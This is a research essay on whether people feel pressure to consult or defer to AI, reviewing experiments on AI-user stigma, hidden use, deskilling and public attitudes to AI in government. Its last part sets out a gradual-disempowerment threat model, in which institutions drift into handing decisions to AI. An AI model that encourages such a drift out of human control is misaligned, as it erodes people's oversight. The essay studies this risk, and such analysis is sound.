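Jonathan Bogard and Suzanne Shu (2022) argued that much of people's apparent aversion to algorithms is an aversion to doing something unusual. In one of their experiments, 1,168 Americans read about a patient who had a blood test analysed by either a doctor or an algorithm. The analysis was wrong, and participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the patient would regret the choice. Participants expected 1.7 points more regret from choosing the algorithm when doctors usually did such analyses, but about half a point more from choosing the doctor when algorithms usually did them.

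In another of their experiments, which involved real money, 911 people watched either a talent scout or an algorithm predict how ten baseball players would perform. They then read either that professional teams usually relied on scouts or that they usually relied on algorithms. They could tie their bonus to the forecaster they had watched or switch to the one they hadn't. People were much more likely to switch if they had watched the type that teams didn't usually rely on. The scout's and the algorithm's predictions were identical, but each participant saw only one set, so some may have reasonably inferred that teams relied on the better forecaster and switched for that reason rather than from a desire to conform.

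Kornowicz and colleagues adapted this design to a story about a new employee at a consulting firm and found a weaker effect. The table shows average regret on a five-point scale among the 245 participants in the analysis. It combines the results for colleagues and managers, which did not differ significantly.

| The employee consulted | Most people there ask a senior analyst | Most people there use AI |
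|---|---|---|
| A senior analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| An AI tool | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Participants regretted asking the analyst barely more when AI was the usual choice than when the analyst was, and even then they regretted it less than using AI. In terms of the worked example, AI's popularity reduced the stigma of consulting it but added no penalty for abstaining. In Bogard and Shu's blood test, by contrast, ignoring a common algorithm did carry a penalty.

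The setting may explain the difference. A computer that analyses blood samples is specialised and, in the story, 99% accurate, while asking an experienced colleague for advice is respectable in any office. Most personal decisions are probably more like the office example, since few people would criticise the nurse for asking her sister instead of a chatbot. In both experiments the alternative to AI was a human expert, so neither tested how people regard someone who asks nobody. If a norm of consulting AI is emerging, that person might be the first to be criticised.

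People may also keep consulting each other partly to share responsibility, because an employee can't blame a chatbot as easily as a colleague. In their explanations, some participants in Kornowicz's experiment who had asked the analyst when AI was the norm shifted the blame for the bad report to the analyst.

The effect is also large when people judge institutions. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, asked 594 Americans how colleges should select applicants. Participants read that either an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who later dropped out. They also read which of the two methods about 85% of colleges used. The table shows how many recommended the method that had made the mistakes.

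| Which method made the mistakes | Most colleges use admissions officers | Most colleges use algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officer | 55% | 18% |
| Algorithm | 11% | 19% |

When algorithms were the usual method, participants were far less loyal to an admissions officer who had made mistakes, but only slightly more forgiving of an algorithm that had. A common practice may therefore benefit most when the alternative fails, and seeing an algorithm fail can still put people off it.

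This experiment cannot isolate the effect of popularity, because participants who read that most colleges used a method also read that this college had used it for ten years and that colleges depended on it. Either of those other details could have made the method seem more reliable or harder to replace. A second experiment, on testing loudspeakers for faults, combined the same three details.

These experiments are good evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when they believe others use it, but weak evidence that people feel obliged to use it, because the experiments described what others do, not what others expect.

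### Misjudging what others do

People respond to what they think others do, and they often misjudge it. The classic example of this misjudgment, called pluralistic ignorance, comes from Prentice and Miller's 1993 studies of drinking at Princeton University. Students said they were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which summarizes three of the studies, covering 468 students, those who thought their views differed from the norm were also less likely to act on them and felt more alienated.

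Consulting AI can turn from a habit into an expectation when people hide their doubts about it. At a party where everyone drinks and nobody mentions feeling uneasy, each guest may conclude that the others are enjoying themselves. People could make the same error about AI. If colleagues always mention asking a chatbot for advice but never mention ignoring its answer, each might greatly overestimate how much the others rely on AI.

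The few studies that compare people's guesses with actual use have mixed results. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an elite college guessed on average that 65% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62% said they used it at least occasionally. Students probably overestimated regular use by more than three points, because fewer than 62% would say they used it regularly. The programming students in the 2024 study also overestimated how much their classmates used language models.

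*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people in the United States underestimated how common it is to write messages with a chatbot. On average, they guessed that 42% of people do so, and they thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues were less likely to do it than the general public.

Visibility probably explains the difference. Students work side by side and talk about their assignments, while a message written by a chatbot looks much like any other. Asking a chatbot whether to leave a husband is probably hard for others to notice too, as with the messages. If so, people will underestimate how many of their friends do it, which would slow the growth of any expectation that people should. These studies also measured only beliefs about use. People could guess correctly how many of their friends consult AI and still be wrong about how many think everyone should.

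Publicity can correct such mistakes and help create a norm. In the worked example, publishing the true share of people who consult AI would have the same effect as making all use visible, so the group that had stalled at one third would start growing again. According to *Generative AI in Higher Education*, whether correcting students' beliefs is desirable depends on what AI does for them. Their overestimates may speed up a useful change if AI helps them learn, but may lead too many of them to use it if it prevents them from developing skills.

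Telling people that others do something can influence them even when few people do it, as Kornowicz and colleagues note from research on sustainable shopping. Telling them that the behaviour is becoming more common might be especially effective. "One in ten people asks AI for personal advice" implies that most people don't, but "twice as many people as last year ask AI for personal advice" implies that most people soon might. Someone who expects to be in the minority next year has a reason to change now. Altman's remark about young people's life decisions could influence listeners in this way whether or not it is accurate. Bogard and Shu suggest that news of a trend could increase the use of algorithms, but they did not test this.

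### Usefulness or expectation?

A simpler theory is that people consult chatbots because they are useful, and that more people do so as the chatbots improve. The worked example shows how hard this is to rule out. When half of all use was visible and people were penalized for abstaining, the share who consulted settled at 50%. The share would also be 50% if everyone ignored what others did, the stigma stayed at 0.8, and better chatbots raised everyone's benefit by 0.3. A survey that counted users could not distinguish the two cases.

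Evidence that people are more likely to consult AI when their friends do would not be enough to show that they are expected to. Friends often have similar jobs, ages and problems, so they may find a chatbot useful for the same reasons. Direct observation is also difficult because people's interactions with language models are largely private, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing what people know about others' chatbot use without changing the chatbot. For example, they could take people about to make a real decision, such as whether to accept a job, and tell a random half how many others in their position consulted a chatbot first. If this information made no difference to whether people consulted one, usefulness would be the better explanation.

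If the news did make a difference, participants might still be treating other people's choices as evidence that chatbots give good advice. To test for an expectation, the researchers would need to give everyone the same information about how good the advice is, then tell a random half that their friends will find out whether they asked for it. The advice is equally useful either way, so if people consulted the chatbot more when their friends would know, and said they wanted to avoid seeming careless, that would be good evidence of a norm. A similar experiment could test for a norm of deference by letting everyone consult the chatbot and telling half of them that their friends will learn whether they followed its advice.

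People might also consult AI less when others will find out. That would suggest that disapproval for using it worries them more than criticism for ignoring it. The freelance workers in Almog's study behaved as if this were true, following AI less when an evaluator could see them doing so.

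## Does stigma against using AI hold the norm back?

Stigma probably holds back a norm of deferring to AI more than a norm of consulting it. People think less of colleagues who use AI, and clinicians in one experiment thought even less of a doctor who let it decide. Workers also follow AI less when someone who controls their prospects can see them do it. But the stigma is much weaker among people who use AI often, and many people respond by hiding their use instead of giving it up.

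### What colleagues think of AI users

The social evaluation penalty is the lower rating people get from others for using AI. The term comes from Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, who ran four experiments with 4,439 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

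In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool. The second experiment showed that these fears were justified. Its 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. The employee's age, gender and job made no difference. Since other kinds of help did not lower the ratings as much, the penalty isn't just for needing help.

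The third experiment tested whether such impressions affect hiring. In it, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't either, while managers who used it more often were more likely to choose the daily user. They may have favoured people who work as they do. Even so, the result suggests that where most managers use AI, candidates who don't use it could become the ones penalised.

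In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as taking notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, where participants saw AI users as slightly better suited than others. Reif told Dolan that the participants were judging strangers from a short description. The penalty may be smaller for a colleague who already has a reputation for hard work.

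Engineers also judge one another this way. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code, and some read that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men's ratings did not fall.

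The expected penalty may have kept some engineers at the company from using its AI tool. A year after its launch, 43% of male engineers and 31% of female engineers had tried it, although the company had installed it on every work device. Engineers who expected a larger penalty were less likely to have tried it, but that may be because people who dislike a tool assume that others look down on it.

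It is unclear whether women generally face more stigma for using AI. Reif and her co-authors found no difference by gender, but Fortune (2026) reports an experiment with identical AI-assisted CVs in which the woman's CV was twice as likely as the man's to raise doubts about competence.

Using AI can also make people less trusted. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use fell by 20%. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, so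 people who expect to be found out do better to disclose it first.

Atlassian, a software company that sells workplace AI tools, ran a similar experiment in spring 2026. It asked 961 American office workers to judge the same email from an imaginary colleague, with or without a note saying that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project. Atlassian's headline claim, that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", is hard to interpret without the underlying ratings, since ten times a very small share could still be small. When the colleague said that AI had helped the team and the client, rather than that it had saved the writer time, the share who would recommend the colleague rose from 43% to 51%, but this was still lower than for a colleague who didn't mention AI.

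### Following AI while an evaluator watches

Most of these experiments test what people think of someone who used AI to produce something, so they provide little evidence about deference. Almog's field experiment with freelance workers tested deference more directly.

Almog hired 450 Americans through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "truck". Workers chose a category and then saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. If the AI disagreed with them, they could keep their answer or switch. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chances of doing the job again for double the pay. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

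| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55% | 56% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Every worker received the AI's advice on every image, so fear of the evaluator could not change whether they consulted it. It could change only how often they gave up their own answer for the AI's. What they cut back on was therefore deference, or something close to it. (Some of those who switched may have looked again and recognised the bear for themselves.)

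Workers did not make up for this by becoming more selective. Almog calculated that rejecting 14% of the accepted recommendations at random would have lowered accuracy by about as much. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good record did not help either, even though they all knew that the specialist had been instructed to consider only how accurate a worker would be at the same AI-assisted task.

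Almog's model shows why a cost to one's reputation leads to worse decisions. Let κ be the probability that the AI is right, and p the worker's confidence in her own answer. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever

p < κ

If each switch also harms her reputation, and she would give up λ in accuracy to avoid that harm, she switches only when

p < κ − λ

Almog estimated the penalty by having returning workers score one another. They earned more if the people they rated highly did well, so they had good reason to care only about accuracy. Yet each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered a worker's score by 0.36 points, while each extra percentage point of accuracy raised it by 1. If the worker expects evaluators like these, λ is 0.36. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, she then switches to its answer only when she is less than 49% sure of her own. If she is 60% sure,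 she keeps her answer, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

Workers seemed to worry about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose a compliment for Almog's company to include in its public feedback. Among those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use, 26% chose to be praised for confidence in their own judgment, compared with 12% of the others. Almog had reminded the first group that heavy reliance on AI might concern employers, which may have exaggerated the difference. But the reminder came after the image task, so it can't explain why workers had followed the AI less.

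Accuracy fell only modestly, and workers still followed the AI in most disagreements. They were also competing for a contract, so they had more reason than most people to worry about appearances. But in a companion experiment without such incentives, Almog again found that people relied on AI less because of how it might look.

### Laziness or deference?

The clearest evidence that people distinguish consulting AI from deferring to it comes from medicine. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals to rate a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

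| How the doctor made the decision | Clinical skill | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used AI to verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used AI as the primary decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Clinicians penalised the doctor for consulting AI, and more than doubled the penalty when AI came first, even though they rated AI's value for accurate assessment slightly above the middle of the scale. Doctors may therefore lose their colleagues' respect by following AI, but they may also lose a lawsuit by ignoring it, since the mock jurors blamed a radiologist for overruling a correct AI. The clinicians answered in August and September 2024, however, and may have become more tolerant since.

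Other evidence suggests that people mainly object to AI users getting something for little effort. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), a representative sample of 491 Britons could punish AI users at their own expense. Other people had earlier earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in five pictures. In most cases, they could get the correct answers from an AI by pressing a button. Each penny a participant spent destroyed five pence of someone's bonus and gained the participant nothing. The table shows the average share of the bonus that participants destroyed.

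| Pictures on which the person used AI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment recorded the use | 10% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 36% |
| The person reported the use | 12% | 15% | 18% | 24% | 28% | 32% |

The more people used AI, the more participants punished them. But the task was counting frogs among pictures of broccoli, which hardly requires judgment, so participants were probably punishing people for getting money they hadn't earned, not for deferring to AI. They also punished people who said they hadn't used AI slightly more than people the experiment had recorded as not using it, presumably because they suspected that some of those claims were lies. As AI becomes common, people who do their own work may find it harder to get credit for it.

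Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the loss of trust in a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They found that disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, the person less committed and the work less authentic, and they argue that these impressions together lower trust. As AI use spreads, it should stop seeming unusual. The other two impressions may last longer, because a manager can get used to AI-written reports and still believe that their authors took less trouble.

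### Apologies, love letters and art

Outside work, people object most to AI in messages that are supposed to show care. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues with 3,935 British participants. Participants were particularly harsh on people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, judging them less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They still judged these people more negatively when they had finished the text themselves, had a good reason for using AI or were honest about it. Using AI to write code or plan a schedule drew much less criticism.

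An apology is valuable partly because it takes effort, so a machine-written one can suggest that the sender doesn't care. That objection doesn't apply to someone who asks a chatbot whether he owes his brother an apology and then writes it himself. Stigma could therefore discourage AI-written messages but do little to stop people from asking AI to judge a quarrel. There is little direct evidence on how people regard a friend who lets a chatbot make a personal decision. Researchers could test this by describing the nurse's move to a distant hospital and varying whether she followed her own judgment, her sister's advice or a chatbot's.

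Some artists and writers have organised to resist AI. Illustrators filled the portfolio website ArtStation with anti-AI images in December 2022. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. These campaigns were mostly about jobs, pay and companies' use of artists' work to train models, not about people taking a chatbot's advice.

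Campaigns against AI use may work against a norm of using it, because they give people a respectable reason to abstain. An illustrator who refuses on principle doesn't look careless or out of date, at least to other illustrators. But such campaigns probably account for only a small part of non-use. Most Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that they weren't interested.

### Deterred or hidden?

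Stigma could make people use AI less, or use it just as much but hide it. Only using it less would directly reduce deference, but both would slow the growth of the norm.

Interviews suggest that students often hide their AI use. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, most said they hid it from classmates and instructors. One switched tabs when a professor was near. Eight felt comfortable sharing it in some settings, such as with close friends or where others were already using AI openly. Besides disapproval, students may fear being accused of cheating and formally punished. Unclear rules make this worse. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), some people whose departments had no AI policy decided it was safest to say nothing.

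Workers hide AI use too. One worker in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) avoided mentioning it to older colleagues because it was "best not to agitate them". The study found that this secrecy keeps people from learning how their colleagues use AI. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said they would probably be ashamed to admit using AI tools, while another, a lecturer, was reluctant to tell colleagues who "are in love with AI" about a failed experiment with it. People can therefore feel pressure to hide their doubts about AI as well as their use of it.

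Surveys disagree about how much workers hide their AI use. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 American office workers, nearly 80% said they were entirely open with managers and colleagues about using AI. That may be an overestimate, because people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it from a survey. Even if the figure is accurate, about a fifth conceal at least some use.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid studies on Prolific to check whether they underreport their AI use. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Other respondents saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. This method gave an estimate of 14%, which was not significantly different.

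The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on a study. About 63% of the survey respondents used ChatGPT that often. If those weekly users behaved like the 408 workers, roughly 43% of all respondents had used it on a study, three to four times the estimates from the two survey methods.

Embarrassment is probably not the main reason for this gap, because people admitted little more when their answers were secret. Many may have forgotten using ChatGPT, since it had helped with only 1% of the 408 workers' submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for almost two-thirds of those. Some may also not have thought that asking a chatbot a single question counted as help. The study shows that people under-report AI use, but not that stigma makes them do so. The rate of hidden use in these studies also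 did not detectably rise in more than three years.

Almog's experiment gives the best evidence that stigma deters people from following AI, but workers followed it less only when the evaluator could see them do it. Conversations with a chatbot about a marriage or a moral problem are usually private, so people can follow its advice without saying where it came from. This fits Pew's finding that fear of being judged keeps few Americans away from chatbots. In private life, stigma probably affects what people say about AI more than how they use it.

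### Does the stigma fade?

People who use AI are much more forgiving of others who do. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, frequent users in Reif's experiments were less likely to think AI users lazy, and the penalty disappeared among them. In the emoji experiment, regular users increased their punishment less as AI use rose. These differences do not prove that familiarity changes people's minds, because people who never objected to AI may also have been the first to try it.

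A workplace where almost everyone uses AI provides a better test. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly 98% of whom used AI to write code themselves, to review four pieces of code. The engineers were told whether the author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to how competent the author seemed, although reviewers rated junior authors lower for identical code.

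By contrast, only 41% of engineers had tried the AI tool at the company where Gai and colleagues found a penalty. Reviewers there who had not adopted AI rated AI users' competence 0.46 standard deviations lower, while the difference among reviewers who had adopted it was 0.02. Together, the two studies suggest that the stigma against using AI for a task can disappear once nearly everyone does so.

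The Microsoft result calls for some caution because most of the researchers worked for the company, which sells AI coding tools, and they had not registered their analysis in advance. They also did not check whether every reviewer noticed the disclosure, although some clearly did, since reviewers mentioned AI much more often when the disclosure was present.

Schilke and Reimann are less optimistic because they found that trust fell even among people who used AI often, although Butler and colleagues note that the loss was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably. Differences between tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Programmers see AI as a normal tool for writing code, while students may still expect a professor to read their essays. If so, the stigma will fade task by task, and using AI to write wedding vows may remain embarrassing long after using it for a spreadsheet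 is ordinary.

The stigma may even reverse. Atlassian found that the penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared among people who said their teams celebrated AI use, though people who like AI may choose such teams or describe them more favourably. Molly Sands, who heads the company's research team, said that in her part of the technology industry, people who never use AI have to justify themselves. The fourth test for a norm is whether people have to explain themselves in this way. But her remark is about using AI rather than deferring to it, and a colleague who explained a decision by saying that the AI had told her to make it might still lose respect.

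People who expect the stigma to fade can point to online dating as a precedent. In Pew's surveys of American internet users, the share who agreed that people who use online dating are desperate fell from 29% in 2005 to 21% in 2013, while the share who thought it a good way to meet people rose from 44% to 59%. By 2017, about 39% of new heterosexual couples in the United States had met online, according to research by the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues.

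Online dating became common while a substantial minority still looked down on it. It also remained optional, since few people would ask a woman who met her husband through friends to explain why she hadn't used an app. Asking AI for advice could become acceptable in the same way and remain a custom rather than an obligation.

Dating apps are a weaker precedent for deference because they suggest whom to meet but leave users to decide whom to marry. Using one is also harder to hide than taking a chatbot's advice, because friends usually ask a couple how they met. A nurse explaining why she took a job two hours away can easily leave out that she consulted a chatbot.

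## How could a norm of deference make giving up control feel natural?

If people got used to letting AI make their personal decisions, letting it decide for courts or governments might not seem like much of a change. Control could then pass to AI without anyone proposing it or having a chance to refuse. Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument, but not much supports the last one. Americans use AI far more than they did in 2024, yet most still object to it making political or legal decisions.

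### How AI could change culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens, but it would have less reason if it depended on taxes from AI companies' profits. People could therefore lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it.

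Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as an evolutionary process in which beliefs, customs and stories compete to spread. Until now, these have needed people to pass them on. This has limited the harm they do, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it usually died out with them. If AI systems increasingly write, select and pass on ideas, harmful ones could survive longer.

Three factors would draw people towards AI. First, it supplies things that people are short of, including patience, affection, mentoring and therapy. Second, societies lack "cultural antibodies", the defences that people learn against a new technology's risks. People became warier of the internet only after decades of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, and they have had little time to learn about clever propaganda bots or charming digital partners. Third, abstaining becomes a greater disadvantage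 as others adopt AI. Someone who avoids it misses more of what her friends watch and talk about, and people might eventually need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

### From private advice to public decisions

Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss a norm of deference, but such a norm could explain why people would let this happen. The argument has five steps:

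1. Consulting AI becomes the default, so people have to defend decisions they made without it.
2. When a decision goes wrong, blame falls on whoever overruled the AI.
3. People don't notice how much they rely on AI, or they notice and like it.
4. They get less practice at deciding alone and lose confidence in their ability to do it.
5. Institutions hand their decisions to AI. This looks like more of the same, and there is no moment at which anyone chose it.

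Parts of this come from Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that people who abstain will start to miss out, though not that others will criticise them. They also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which resembles the loss of practice in step 4, and they describe a loss of control with no decisive moment. The steps about blame and unnoticed reliance are inferences, as is the idea that private habits make a public handover seem ordinary.

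Kulveit and colleagues explain the handover of control mainly by competition. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to companies that don't. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate board that goes against its AI's advice, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Competition could produce the handover without any norm of deference, but a norm would make it easier because fewer directors would want to go against the AI.

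Sharma and colleagues also connect individual conversations to the larger process. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI alone. If the humans in those teams mostly passed on the AI's output, and the teams still won because they were faster, important work could drift away from human values while a person was nominally in charge of it.

### Does consulting AI become the default?

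Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 American adults surveyed in July 2026 had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Among employed adults, 31% said their job requires them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". The survey used an online panel that people join by choice, so its figures may overstate AI use among American adults.

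Talking to a chatbot about personal matters also seems to make people want to do it again. In a trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said separately whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

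| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed only impersonal topics, so using ChatGPT every day was not enough to shift them. Most people in every group still said they would choose a human. The trial measured what people said they would do, not whom they turned to afterwards. It also concerned sharing personal matters, which someone can do without deferring to the reply.

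In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days. Afterwards, they thought it slightly more acceptable for people to seek advice from a chatbot (a rise of 0.17 points) and much more acceptable to share intimate information with one (0.74 points). In two of the three groups, participants also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Every group used a chatbot, so it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed to these changes.

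These studies suggest that consulting AI becomes more acceptable with use, which is much weaker than a norm that makes people defend decisions they made without it. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described acquaintances who told them to just "ask ChatGPT", which resembles the pressure such a norm would exert, but they cited this as a sign that the acquaintances depended on AI too much.

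### Who gets the blame?

Mock jurors blamed a radiologist more if she had overruled an AI that turned out to be right. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a contrary result outside medicine. Participants judged people who had received advice before making a selfish or generous choice. They held those who went against the advice no more responsible for their choice when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a person.

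When someone followed advice, participants also shifted slightly more of the responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, a difference of two or three points. The extra regret over using AI in Kornowicz and colleagues' office experiment fits this pattern.

Someone who wants to avoid blame may therefore do better to ask a colleague than an AI, except in fields where people believe that AI is more accurate than the professional. The radiologist's case may also be unusual because jurors could learn that the AI had been right about whether the scan showed a bleed, whereas nobody can establish that advice to leave a husband was right.

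### Do people notice, and do they mind?

People misjudge what they use chatbots for, and they often give high ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a loss of control over culture would be especially hard to notice. Someone who loses her job to AI knows it, but culture shapes what people find beautiful, meaningful or worth protecting. If AI gradually changed those preferences, people would feel only that they wanted different things, and no sense of loss would prompt them to resist.

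This is possible but hard to test, because users would be contented if the theory were right, but also if AI had done no harm. So far, people don't seem contented. Half of the Americans in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. The share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People may not notice their reliance on AI in a given week, but many are uneasy about where it is leading.

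### Do skill and confidence decline?

Short experiments have found that people do worse on a task after AI has helped them with it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems (10% compared with 7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

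The first trial found a larger gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its design exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed about a quarter of the people working alone but only 3% of those with the chatbot, who could get the answers from it. The group without AI therefore ended up with fewer weak students.

How people used the chatbot may matter more than whether they had one. In the second trial, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had a chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task. The trial took about 15 minutes, which is too short to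 show that anyone permanently lost a skill.

Longer studies of doctors have conflicting results. The claim that endoscopists get worse at working without AI after using it comes from a Polish study. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with similar direct evidence and notes that differences in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

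A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. The results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding such a polyp, which is smaller than the 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma reported in the Polish study. The two studies measured slightly different outcomes and included few doctors, so it remains unclear whether using the software weakens doctors' skills.

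Relying on AI may lower people's confidence even when it doesn't reduce their skill. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did one writing task without AI, together with AI or by copying its answer, and then did another task without AI. Those who copied felt nearly 10% less confident in their ability than those who had written without AI, and their confidence was still lower after the second task. Those who worked on their own ideas with AI lost almost no confidence. This resembles the difference between asking for answers and asking for hints, and suggests that deferring to AI may be worse for confidence than consulting it.

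People can also become more confident in a skill as they get worse at it, and would then see no reason to practise. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 27% of participants reported becoming better at detecting false news with AI's help, while their performance declined.

This research covers fractions, scans, office writing and news, where researchers can check the results or ask people about a task they have just done. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that almost no one has studied whether people who let a chatbot make their personal decisions become worse at making them. Someone who has spent five years asking a chatbot about every disagreement with her husband may have lost the habit of working out what she wants, or she may have learned some useful questions to ask herself.

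### Would people let AI govern?

In surveys, people answer very differently when asked whether AI could decide well than when asked whether it should decide. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. In the United States, Quinnipiac (2026) asked about medical scans, and Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* covers likely voters aged 18 to 39.

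| What people supported or agreed with | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone reads medical scans, if it is proven more accurate than humans | Quinnipiac | 3% |
| AI decides community matters on people's behalf | CIP | 3.7% |
| AI has the final say on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | Rutgers | under 10% for each |
| AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than elected representatives | CIP | 36.6% |
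| AI controls most public policy in place of most lawmakers | Rasmussen Reports | 41% |
| AI helps people understand community issues while they decide | CIP | 49.7% |

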